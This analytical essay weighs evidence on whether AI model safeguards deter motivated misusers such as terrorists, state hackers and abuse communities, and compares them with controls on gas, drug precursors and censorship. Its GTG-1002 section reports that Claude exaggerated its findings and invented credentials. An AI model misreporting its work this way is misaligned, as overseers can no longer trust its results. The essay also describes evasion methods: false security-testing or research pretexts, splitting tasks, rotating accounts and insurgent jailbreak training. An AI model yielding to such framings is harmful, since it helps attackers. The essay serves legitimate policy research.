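People who make sexual images of children have gone further than most cybercriminals in adapting models. Hughes and colleagues cite a study from Anglia Ruskin University which found that abuse communities retrain generative models, partly to suit their own purposes and partly to remove the developers' restrictions. Retraining generally requires a downloaded copy of the model.

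Almost every condition in the argument about motivated actors holds for this group. Its members want the material badly, and a model they can download is good enough. The images are illegal in themselves, so using a service that keeps records is dangerous. Members also form communities, so one skilled person can retrain a model and others can use it. More refusals from a hosted image generator will do little to stop them.

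Safeguards on hosted models can still prevent some of this harm. Grok produced an estimated 23,000 images of children in eleven days through an ordinary account on a large social network, where anyone could request them. Some of the people responsible may have belonged to abuse communities, but it's unlikely that most did, given how publicly they acted. OpenAI's reports of such material also show that many people still bring it to a monitored service. A safeguard can stop people who would never have made the effort to retrain a model, even if it misses committed offenders who use retrained models to produce the same kind of image.

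### People who leave no record

All these records leave out two important groups of people. Someone who asks for help with a crime, is refused and drops the idea won't appear in a threat report and probably won't complain on a forum, so safeguards look less effective than they are. The records also miss anyone who gets the help and is never noticed, which makes safeguards look more effective.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask a model for criminal help. After a refusal, 9,000 give up and 1,000 keep trying. Of those, 400 succeed, and the developer later catches 100 of the 400 and publishes their cases. Then 96% of the people who asked got no help from that model, but every published case involves someone who got past the safeguards, so a reader might wrongly conclude that refusals stop nobody. The reader would also miss 300 of the 400 successes.

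The two errors don't cancel out, because they affect different quantities. Leaving out people who gave up makes the share who get past the safeguards look too high, and leaving out offenders who were never caught makes the amount of harm look too low. A critic can therefore conclude from the published cases that determined criminals defeat every safeguard, while a developer can conclude from the same cases that there are few offenders and that it caught them all.

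The choice of which cases to publish adds a further bias. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel activity it found and "aren't typical misuse." That selects for skilled and ambitious offenders, though perhaps not for careful ones. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed their own server's address and several passwords, and a more cautious criminal would have been harder to catch.

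Forums have the opposite problem, since they are open to anyone and attract many beginners, while serious groups tend to talk in private. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if models had transformed cybercrime by the end of 2025, members would have started selling tools and guides based on them. This argument is persuasive for methods that people can package and sell, but less so for someone like the extortionist of August 2025, who had no reason to share a profitable method with competitors.

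Developers could remove some of the uncertainty by publishing, from their existing logs, how many accounts made a clearly criminal request, how many stopped after the first refusal, and how many tried again over the following weeks. This would give the first direct estimate of how quickly people give up, although people who switched to another service would be counted as having quit.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest tracking what criminals charge to get around the restrictions on image services. If demand hadn't changed, a rising price would suggest that evasion had become harder. Demand evidently did change when Grok offered the same kind of image for free, so interpreting the price would also require knowing how many people were buying.

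## Evidence from violent attackers and state-backed groups

People who set out to kill and hackers who work for governments are closer to the "highly motivated" attackers in the original argument than most of Grok's users were. Some of them used commercial chatbots, and police or the developers later read the conversations. Those records are fairly good evidence of what the attackers asked for, but much weaker evidence of whether the answers affected the attacks, because nobody can rerun an attack without the chatbot.

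### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The explosion injured seven people, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The man inside, Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before it. Fortune (2025) reported that Livelsberger, a special forces soldier who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. He asked it about explosives and ammunition, and about what he could legally buy and where.

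OpenAI said in a statement that it designs its models to refuse harmful instructions, and that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity. The statement was reproduced by the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports on harm involving AI. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with the questions he asked, since a search engine can also find shops and explain state laws. Livelsberger also had far more military training than most people. ChatGPT may have saved him some time, but he could probably have carried out the attack without it.

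The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 did much more damage. It gutted the clinic and killed the bomber, Guy Bartkus, who opposed human procreation (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*). In January he had asked an AI chat application how to make an explosion more powerful, according to the federal complaint described in iNFOnews.ca's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*. Officials did not name the application, and they released more detail about his questions than about its answers.

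Bartkus also had a human collaborator. Prosecutors accused Daniel Park, whom he had met on an online forum, of supplying about 270 pounds of an explosive precursor. Park spent two weeks at Bartkus's home early in 2025, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported, and the two men experimented in the garage, according to Ding and colleagues. According to the complaint, Park made his first purchases in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released. The attack therefore depended mainly on materials and a partner that the chatbot did not provide. Even if the bombing would have happened anyway, the chatbot's advice could have made the explosion larger. Park died in custody in June 2025, so the allegations against him were never tested at trial.

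In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. According to WYSU (2026), Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus. In April 2026 Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI denied responsibility and told the Washington Examiner that ChatGPT had provided "factual responses" (*Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter*).

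The gun reportedly came from Ikner's home, where his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, kept an old service pistol. Advice about timing could have increased the number of victims, but Ikner was a student on the campus and presumably knew when it was busy. Uthmeier based his description on an initial review of the chat logs, and the prosecutors in the murder case have been more cautious about discussing the logs before trial, according to WPTV, a Florida television station.

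In a fourth case, India's National Investigation Agency filed charges in May 2026 over a bombing in Delhi the previous November, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Investigators say the main suspect, whom they link to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about building explosive rockets. The Delhi bomb was in a car, so what he learned about rockets may not have contributed to the deaths, and he had YouTube as a source besides ChatGPT.

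None of these four attackers is known to have used a chatbot for a step he could not have completed without one. There is little public evidence on refusals, because police and prosecutors have released the attackers' questions more readily than full conversations. The released questions do show that attackers often make ordinary requests. A question about a shop's stock or a campus timetable may give a model no sign of what the user intends.

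The threat of prison would probably have done little to deter these attackers. The Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Delhi attackers all died in their attacks, as did the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose account OpenAI had banned eight months earlier. A report to the police could have mattered more. In Palm Springs, nearly four months passed between the questions and the bombing. OpenAI found an account it believed to be Ikner's and gave the information to the police, but only after the shooting.

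### Larger counts, and a test of refusals

These are some of the best-documented cases. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", involving at least 11 tools. It links them to more than 70 deaths. That figure isn't an estimate of how many deaths a model's refusal would have prevented, and for attacks like the one in Las Vegas the number may be very small.

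Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, built a similar database and found that plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to generate pictures of the planned attack, and to refine their plans in conversation. Broekaert and Webber see a notable rise in such cases in 2025. Some increase was likely even if chatbots made nobody more dangerous, because far more people were using them and investigators had learned to look for chat logs.

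Tech Against Terrorism also graded almost 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests based on real terrorist uses. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and about a third of responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. They refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, getting firearms and improvised chemical weapons. Guns and knives are familiar and take little expertise to use, so developers who concentrate on rarer, more technical weapons fail to address much of ordinary violence.

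Only four of the 27 models were closed, and two of the open ones had no refusal training left, so the results do not describe what a typical ChatGPT user would encounter. The test may also understate what a persistent person could get, because each request was a single message with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The share of requests the models fulfilled rose from 17% to 42% when the testers presented the same requests as research, a lie an attacker can tell without any technical skill.

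### Terrorist organisations

An organisation can train people to use chatbots and keep trying after individual members lose patience, but most analysts expected terrorist groups to use AI mainly for publicity. According to CSIS, the Islamic State's Afghan branch reportedly held training courses for its propaganda arm from 2023, and it produced computer-generated news bulletins after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. CSIS singles out translation as particularly useful to movements that recruit across borders. A group affiliated with al-Qaeda has reportedly offered workshops on making visual propaganda and a guide to using chatbots to radicalise recruits.

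Safeguards have limited effect on much of this. A model can refuse to praise a massacre, but a sermon or a list of grievances may look like the many legitimate texts that people ask it to translate.

CSIS expects help with planning attacks to be "evolutionary rather than transformational". Terrorist groups tend to stick with familiar methods because a failed experiment wastes money and can expose the whole network. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, similarly criticise the assumption that violent extremists adopt every new technology quickly and skilfully.

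Nobody has measured how groups divide their use of AI between propaganda and weapons. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* points out that, until recently, researchers mostly had to infer jihadists' use of AI from their posts on forums and messaging channels. Those posts overrepresent propaganda, because groups publish their propaganda but hide their work on bombs.

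Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, published a study in July 2026 based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. The group is an Islamist insurgency that has killed more than 35,000 people, mostly in north-eastern Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said that both of its main factions had used commercial chatbots to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, improve explosives, plan raids and review what had gone wrong. Much of this is weapons work, and some of it is clearly what safeguards are meant to block.

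The chatbots sometimes refused requests, but former members described the refusals as manageable. Foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State taught selected commanders how to phrase requests and get around restrictions. One session was attended by 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Each faction then set up a specialist unit that ran several paid accounts and switched accounts when one was blocked. The unit asked the trainers for help when a model would not answer, and passed the results to fighters who had no access themselves.

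A fighter working alone might have given up at the first refusal, but inside the organisation he didn't need to know how to jailbreak a model because someone else did. This is the best evidence so far that a determined group can spread the effort of evading safety measures over many users, as buyers do when they share a jailbreak. It also weakens the hope that a lack of technical skill will stop motivated people, at least when they belong to a network with trainers.

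How far the study supports this depends on how reliable the interviews are. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* notes that the study contains no platform records or forensic evidence, and Juelich acknowledges that she could not independently confirm several claims. Since most fighters could not use the chatbots, some interviewees may have been repeating what commanders told them. The training they described took place between 2023 and 2025, and the study did not test whether the same methods work on current models. This matters because UK AISI's timings showed that some safeguards have quickly become harder to get past.

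The study also can't show that the chatbots made Boko Haram more effective, though former members believed they did. One credited AI with teaching his group to send 20 fighters where it would once have sent 200 and lost 60. If that is true, the advice greatly affected the people the group attacked, but the value of small, coordinated units is standard military knowledge. Other advice went badly. The Decoder reports that one faction used AI to work out how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross the army's trenches. In training, eight fighters made the jump and 18 died.

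Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that AI is more likely to improve what such groups already do than to produce new kinds of attack. Boko Haram's use of AI remained conventional. But Juelich found that some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, so the group may not always limit itself to conventional ones.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

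State-backed hackers usually have more skill than terrorist groups and less reason to fear arrest. The most detailed account of such hackers using a commercial model is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The Chinese government denied involvement.

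The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and had it look for weaknesses, write and test exploits, collect passwords and sort the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers chose the targets and approved the important steps, at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion.

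They evaded the safeguards mainly by lying. They told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing its clients' defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Real security companies make similar requests, so a model that refused them all would be useless to many defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor had illustrated this difficulty with phishing emails.

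Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and says the attack's persistence eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then, according to the company, a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. Press reports said up to four, which would be about one in eight targets.

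Monitoring worked roughly as its defenders expect, because an operation with thousands of requests attracted attention, but this happened too late for several victims. It is also unclear what the ban achieved, since Anthropic did not say whether the hackers returned under other names or moved to another model. Losing an account does little harm to a group protected by its own government.

Outside researchers criticized Anthropic for publishing no technical indicators, such as addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could have used to look for the same hackers or check the story. Some security specialists, including several quoted by Ars Technica, doubted that the attackers had got so much more autonomous work out of the model than legitimate users could. Others said the campaign used familiar tools and had a poor success rate. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which first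 claimed thousands of requests per second. The actual figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

The share of the work done by the model is especially hard to interpret, because a count of actions doesn't measure how difficult or important each one was. A scanner that checks a million addresses performs nearly all the actions in a search, and hackers have used scanners for decades. The model could likewise have performed 90% of the actions in an intrusion and still done the easier part, if the human operators made the five decisions on which the intrusion depended. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

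These objections weaken the claim that the attack was nearly autonomous more than the claim that it happened. They also don't undermine the finding most relevant to safeguards: if Anthropic's attribution is right, hackers working for a government with a large AI industry chose a monitored American model. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar had expected governments to rely on their own models. The hackers may have chosen Claude because it was better at the job, or because they didn't expect anyone to notice. If Claude was better, denying such groups access would hinder them, though the refusals they met did not cut off their access.

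### What Google and OpenAI found

GTG-1002's use of a language model was unusually ambitious. Google's threat intelligence group surveyed state-backed users of its Gemini models in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) and found hackers linked to more than twenty countries, with Iran and China the most active. Like other professionals, they mostly used Gemini to research organisations, fix code, translate and write. North Koreans used it to draft cover letters when seeking remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Google concluded that Gemini made these groups more productive but gave them no new abilities.

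Google's report includes a rare description of a state-backed hacker giving up, at least on Gemini. He pasted in a jailbreak from the internet and asked for a program to overwhelm websites with traffic. Gemini refused, and he abandoned the session. Google could not see whether he then wrote the program himself, which would not have been difficult for a professional.

By November 2025, Google was reporting more persistent attempts. A hacker linked to China asked Gemini to help find weaknesses in a system he had already broken into, and it refused. He then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise on deliberately vulnerable systems. Gemini helped him, and he used the same excuse for later requests. Members of an Iranian group posed as students, and one asked for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server. This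 information helped Google disrupt the operation. Using a monitored model can therefore expose a skilled group even when the model answers every question.

In the same report, Google described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. While running on a victim's computer, the malware prompted an open-weight Chinese model, hosted by Hugging Face, to write commands for stealing documents. Displacement of a capable group would look like this, although there is no sign that the hackers had first tried a guarded model and failed. The commands were simple enough that the hackers didn't need the best model to write them.

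In February 2026, Google said it had still not seen any state-backed group achieve a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. Two months later, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, and open-weight models have also improved a good deal since, so Google's conclusion may not hold for groups using today's models.

OpenAI reached a similar view in October 2025. It had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began public reporting in February 2024, and judged that they mostly added AI to existing methods to work faster. A case it published in February 2026 is the clearest example of what happens after a refusal. A user connected to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Some weeks later the user asked it to edit progress reports, which indicated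 that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI found related posts online, but they had attracted little attention.

The refusal kept ChatGPT from planning the campaign but did not stop the campaign. If OpenAI had seen only the first conversation, it could have counted the refusal as a success. Many models are good enough for propaganda and translation, so a government office can switch from one to another with almost no effort.

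### From ordinary tasks to a mass-casualty project

The recorded cases support much of what critics say about attackers' persistence. An insurgent organisation trained people to get around refusals, a hacker invented a contest as an excuse for his requests, and a government office carried on with another tool. All of them were willing to make more effort than the safeguards required. For most of the tasks on record, though, little effort was needed, because the requests were ordinary, an excuse was enough, or another tool would do.

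Most of the tasks also left little room for a model to make a difference. Uplift can't be larger than the chance of failing without help. If a trained soldier would have succeeded nine times in ten, perfect advice can add at most ten percentage points. A novice with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a biological weapon unaided could in principle gain far more, although the laboratory trial with 2025 models found modest gains at best. The recorded attacks therefore can't establish either that a model would be useless for making such a weapon or that a determined person would get the help he needed.

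The absence of a known biological attack planned with a chatbot is weak evidence too. If one in fifty violent people who consult chatbots wanted a biological weapon, thirty cases chosen at random would still include none of them about 55% of the time. Cases that come to light because somebody was shot or something exploded are even less likely to include a person who spent a year in a makeshift laboratory and failed to make a weapon.

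Someone attempting that project would also face different safeguards, since the strongest filters cover biology. A false story about a school assignment or a security test might not get past those filters month after month. A group organised like Boko Haram's AI units, with trainers and spare accounts, is better equipped to keep getting past them than a lone attacker. Even if it got its answers, it would need the laboratory skill and competent management that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

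## Evidence from controls on other dangerous means

Nobody knows how much harm people would have done with language models that had no safeguards, so there is no baseline for measuring what the safeguards prevent. Some older dangers do have a baseline, because official records often show the number of deaths, arrests or attacks before and after a government or an industry made something dangerous harder to get. None of these cases matches a language model closely, but they show what people with strong motives did when an easy option disappeared.

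### Poisonous gas in British homes

In the early 1960s, British household gas contained poisonous carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually removed over the following years. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that 5,714 people died by suicide in England and Wales in 1963, 40% of them by domestic gas. By 1975 the total had fallen to 3,693, with almost none by gas. Suicides were rising in most other European countries over the same period.

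If everyone who would have used gas had turned to another method, the total would not have fallen. These figures imply about 2,290 deaths by gas and 3,430 by other methods in 1963. In 1975 nearly all of the 3,693 deaths were by other methods, about 265 more than in 1963. Even if all of these additional deaths were of people who would otherwise have used gas, they equal only 12% of the 1963 gas deaths.

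Critics have focused on the calculation's assumption that deaths by other methods would have stayed level if the gas had not changed. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) broke down suicides from 1960 to 1971 by age and sex. Gas suicides fell in every group as the carbon monoxide content fell, and he thought a simple causal explanation likely. But suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups, and in certain groups the rise seemed to offset the fall. National totals can hide such displacement if other deaths are falling elsewhere in the population.

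Unemployment may also explain the rise in suicides by other methods. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of +0.88 between the two from 1955 to 1980. If a worsening economy caused the rise, it wasn't caused by people switching from gas. But the correlation is weaker evidence than +0.88 suggests, because any two series that rise over the same decades tend to correlate. It was also lower, at +0.70, from 1964 to 1974.

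Scotland and the Netherlands also removed the carbon monoxide from household gas, apparently with less effect on total suicides. Clarke and Mayhew's *Crime as Opportunity* (1989) concludes that other suicides were rising there at the same time and hid the benefit. That may be right, but critics question the same assumption about the background trend in the English figures.

Still, displacement would have to be several times larger than the raw figures suggest to cancel most of the fall. Clarke and Mayhew infer that people choose suicide partly because they have access to a method that is not too difficult or repugnant, and that blocking opportunities can work "even for deeply motivated acts".

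This bears directly on the premise that highly motivated people will accept great effort, expense or risk. People prepared to die accept the greatest personal risk there is, yet many evidently did not switch to a method they found harder. A single figure for how much time, money or risk someone will accept hides the difference between being willing to die and being willing to use a harder method. One likely reason many didn't switch is that the intention often passed before they found another method. The national statistics don't follow individuals, so they can't confirm this.

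### Ingredients for methamphetamine

People who make and sell drugs have a motive that doesn't pass in an evening. In mid-1995, the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors, the ingredients that become part of the drug. A few distributors handled much of the supply, so closing one could affect the whole market. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the results:

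| Measure | Immediate change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | From 90% to 20% | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Down 50% | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for treatment | Down 35% | Near the old level within 18 months |

If the price is per gram as sold, the cost of a given amount of pure drug rose more than thirteenfold at the worst point. Hospital admissions fell by only half, so much use continued even then. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, although methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%.

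The temporary effect still had some value. If admissions dropped by half and then recovered in a straight line over 18 months, the operation prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months.

The main doubt is whether something else caused the drop. Admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, which makes a general cause such as a shortage of hospital beds unlikely. A more plausible explanation is a federal regulation of the same ingredients introduced that year. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reports that other researchers credited that regulation with a 48% fall in Californian hospital admissions. The two groups of researchers may have been measuring much the same fall.

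Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 such interventions, mostly American, and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. Interventions failed because the rules covered chemicals that producers weren't using, because they affected only small producers, or because suppliers found new sources or routes. In seven of the studies, there was a high risk that some unrelated change had influenced the results.

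American laws from 2004 to 2006 that restricted the sale of certain cold medicines illustrate the last two problems. Police seized 36% fewer illegal laboratories, which taken alone would suggest that the policy worked, but one study found no change in arrests, consumption or price. Another study estimated that the controls at least doubled the cost of domestic production, and that imports from Mexico then offset 62 to 83% of the effect on price.

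Some effects lasted much longer. In 2006 the United States regulated a chemical used to make cocaine, and the share of people who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery up to eight years later. Producers had switched to this chemical as a direct substitute for one that the government regulated in 1989, and that earlier control had reduced the cocaine supply for only a year or two. Production of the substitute surged shortly before the 2006 rule, and Giommoni and colleagues suggest that this surge may explain why the rule worked so well.

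### Metal detectors and the choice of attack

Political violence can show how controls affect people who are both strongly motivated and organised. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modelled the number of each type of attack using recent numbers of every type, and tested whether the level shifted when a new policy began. They could therefore look for substitution, where one type of attack rises as another falls, and for types that rise and fall together.

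Enders and Sandler evaluated six policies and found that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats decreased, but assassinations, kidnappings and hostage sieges increased. Enders later said in a University of Alabama article, *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, that terrorist groups have limited resources and, like businesses, switch to a similar activity when one becomes more expensive.

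Airport metal detectors are among the better-supported measures against terrorism. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime programmes, rates them "promising" for reducing hijackings. The evidence that terrorists switched to other kinds of attack is weaker. According to a summary of a systematic review published by Public Safety Canada, there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures, and airport security may have displaced attacks. Airports adopted the detectors over a short period, which leaves no good comparison group, so anything else that changed terrorists' behaviour at about that time could look like an effect of the detectors.

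A count of attacks is also a poor measure of how safe people were. A group that kidnaps one businessman instead of hijacking an aircraft with 150 passengers has replaced one attack with another but endangered far fewer people. Judging the policy fully requires comparing the deaths and injuries from the attacks that disappeared with those from the attacks that replaced them.

Displacement is less common in ordinary crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit. These evaluations contained 574 checks for knock-on effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, and in 27% crime also fell where the measure did not apply. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the amount of crime prevented.

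These percentages are rough. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or a wider benefit, and it recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. The 574 checks are also not independent, since each evaluation supplied between five and six on average. An evaluation can only find displacement in the places and types of crime it examines, so a study of neighbouring streets would miss a burglar who takes up online fraud.

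The review is therefore evidence against the claim that blocked offenders always go elsewhere, but 26% is not a usable estimate for language models. A chatbot user can switch to another service in minutes, which is easier than finding a new place a thief knows well enough to steal from.

### The Great Firewall

Of these cases, China's internet censorship is the most similar to a refusal by a hosted model, because it blocks information and people can get around it with software. They usually use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the sites they visit from the censor. In *Censored*, Roberts (2018) argues that censorship can be enormously effective even when it is easy to evade.

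Her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) had set out much of the evidence a year earlier. The government mostly reserves punishment for prominent people such as journalists and activists. For everyone else, censorship works like a tax, because getting blocked information takes extra time or money. Surveys found that only 3 to 5% of urban residents used a VPN. People who knew they could get around the block but hadn't tried mostly said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too bothersome. Very few said they were afraid. Those who did get around it were younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics.

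Many people never considered whether getting past the Firewall was worth the effort, because they didn't use the internet or didn't know they could get past it. A post in the Russian-language forum thread *Северная Корея и Китай в действии, в РФ* gives more detail from Roberts's 2015 survey of urban residents. Only 60% had ever used the internet, and 52% of those knew that the Firewall existed and that there were ways around it. That is 31% of everyone surveyed, while 5% had ever got past it. About one in six of the people who knew they could get past the Firewall had therefore done so, which is still a small share but about three times the 5% for everyone surveyed.

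In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) analysed more recent data, from a Chinese surveillance company's leaked reports on internet traffic in Xinjiang in the first seven months of 2023. They estimate that at least 0.4% of the region's people used a VPN each day, and they take 4%, the share of traffic that went abroad, as the maximum. But more than 4% of people could have produced that traffic if most of them used a VPN only briefly. The state also punishes residents of Xinjiang, particularly Uyghurs, far more harshly than people elsewhere in China, so fear probably explains more of the low figure there than in Roberts's surveys.

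Low use of tools for bypassing censorship may also mean that people don't much want the blocked content. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* by giving some of 1,800 university students in Beijing free access to such tools for 18 months. Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. When the researchers also encouraged students to visit foreign news sites for a few months, their use rose and stayed higher afterwards, so the missing interest was fairly easy to create.

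People behaved very differently when they lost something they already used. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Half of its mainland users stopped using it and the other half got around the block, according to the Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship tools. Roberts, who studied the episode with William Hobbs, believes the block led to millions of VPN downloads. Many people then used their VPNs to reach Facebook, Twitter and other sites that had been blocked for years. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern when the pandemic gave people an urgent reason to look for news.

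### How a language model compares

Much of the difference between these outcomes comes from how long the motive lasts, how close the nearest substitute is, and whether others can copy one person's way around the control with almost no effort.

| Control | Motive | Nearest substitute | Copying a way around it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer household gas | Often brief | Methods many people found harder or more repugnant | Nothing to copy | Large, lasting fall in deaths |
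| Limits on drug ingredients | Lasting: profit and addiction | Other chemicals; imports of the same drug | Methods spread, but every batch needs ingredients | Often a large fall, then recovery |
| Airport metal detectors | Lasting, in organised groups | Other ways to take hostages or kill | Each attacker still has to pass the detector | Fewer hijackings, more of some other attacks |
| Chinese censorship | Weak for most people, strong for a few | Popular domestic apps | Software copies easily, but censors block it | A few per cent evade |

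The gas case is encouraging for harms that someone can carry out quickly, before the motive fades. A person who wants to humiliate a former partner tonight may no longer want to next week, so a refusal tonight can prevent the harm altogether. But a biological weapon takes months of work. People with a passing intention would drop the project even if a model answered every question, so we can't credit a safeguard with stopping them. If models come to do more of the work themselves, more people could finish an attack before their intention passes, and a short obstacle could then stop them.

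Removing the carbon monoxide was also more like filtering a model's training data than like a refusal, because it took the danger out of the supply.

How much substitutes weaken a model's safety measures depends on the task. For translation or propaganda, another model can replace a guarded one as well as imported methamphetamine replaced the domestic product. When only the most capable model can do a task and that model is guarded, bad actors are in a similar position to drug producers just after the 1995 operation, who had not yet found new ingredients. The drug market took months to recover, roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up. The cocaine example suggests that a control lasts longer when it also covers the main substitute, but no single AI developer can arrange that.

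Drug producers had income from customers to pay for adapting, which a would-be mass murderer lacks. But they needed new ingredients for every batch, so each control affected them repeatedly, whereas someone who has downloaded a model never needs to get it again. Controls on physical materials, such as the screening of DNA orders, resemble the limits on drug ingredients much more closely than a chatbot's refusals do.

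The metal-detector case is the best guide to how terrorist groups would respond to filters. If filters cover biology much more thoroughly than firearms or knives, a blocked group may choose a weapon it can get help with. Such displacement could still save many lives if the group gave up a plan to start an epidemic. Metal detectors also had an advantage over filters, because a hijacker had to walk through one in person and risked arrest each time. Someone trying to jailbreak a model can fail a hundred times from home, and risks little more than losing his account unless the developer reports him.

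Language models most resemble the Firewall in how easily people can copy ways around their restrictions. A VPN program can spread as easily as a published jailbreak. The Chinese case shows that a freely copied tool may not be widely used when most people have little interest in it or have never heard of it. It also shows that the authorities can keep such a tool from spreading by continuing to attack it. ChinaFile's *Evading the Locknet* attributes an apparent fall in the use of these tools mainly to a government crackdown. Developers do something similar when they patch jailbreaks, but only for the models they host.

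In the Instagram episode, people who lost a harmless service learned to use a tool that also gave them access to everything else that was blocked. Similarly, if a guarded model often refuses ordinary requests, some users may install an unrestricted one for innocent reasons, and they will then have it if they ever want help with something harmful. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

Evidence from the Firewall may also overstate how many would-be attackers give up. Most Chinese users can turn to good domestic apps that the government approves of. Someone who wants to build a weapon has no permitted alternative, so they still lack what they want after a model refuses.

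The controls differ most in how many people can get past them before they fail. By Batke and Edelson's lowest estimate, about 100,000 people in Xinjiang get past the censors every day, yet the policy still works, because a government can shape public opinion by reaching most people. Safeguards against fraud or abusive images can also work when some people get past them, because the harm grows with the number of people involved. A safeguard against mass-casualty weapons could stop the same share of people and still fail if one person who got past it had the skill to finish a weapon.

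## Which actors developers design their safeguards to stop

A company that sells a model has to decide which attackers its safeguards should stop and how reliably. Anthropic has published several detailed statements of its decisions. In them, it concedes much of the critics' argument about motivated actors, though partly for a different reason.

### Misuse and theft

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. The ASL-3 deployment standard covers misuse through the company's products, and the security standard covers theft of the model's weights, the parameters that would let a thief run it without the company's filters.

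The two standards target different attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the deployment standard focuses on individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said the measures did not aim to prevent other kinds of harm, block single facts that anyone can look up, or defend against jailbreaks that aren't universal. At first, the new filters covered only biological weapons.

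The security standard has a longer list, which covers criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and insiders who can get access to the systems that handle the weights. Before May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic (2026)).

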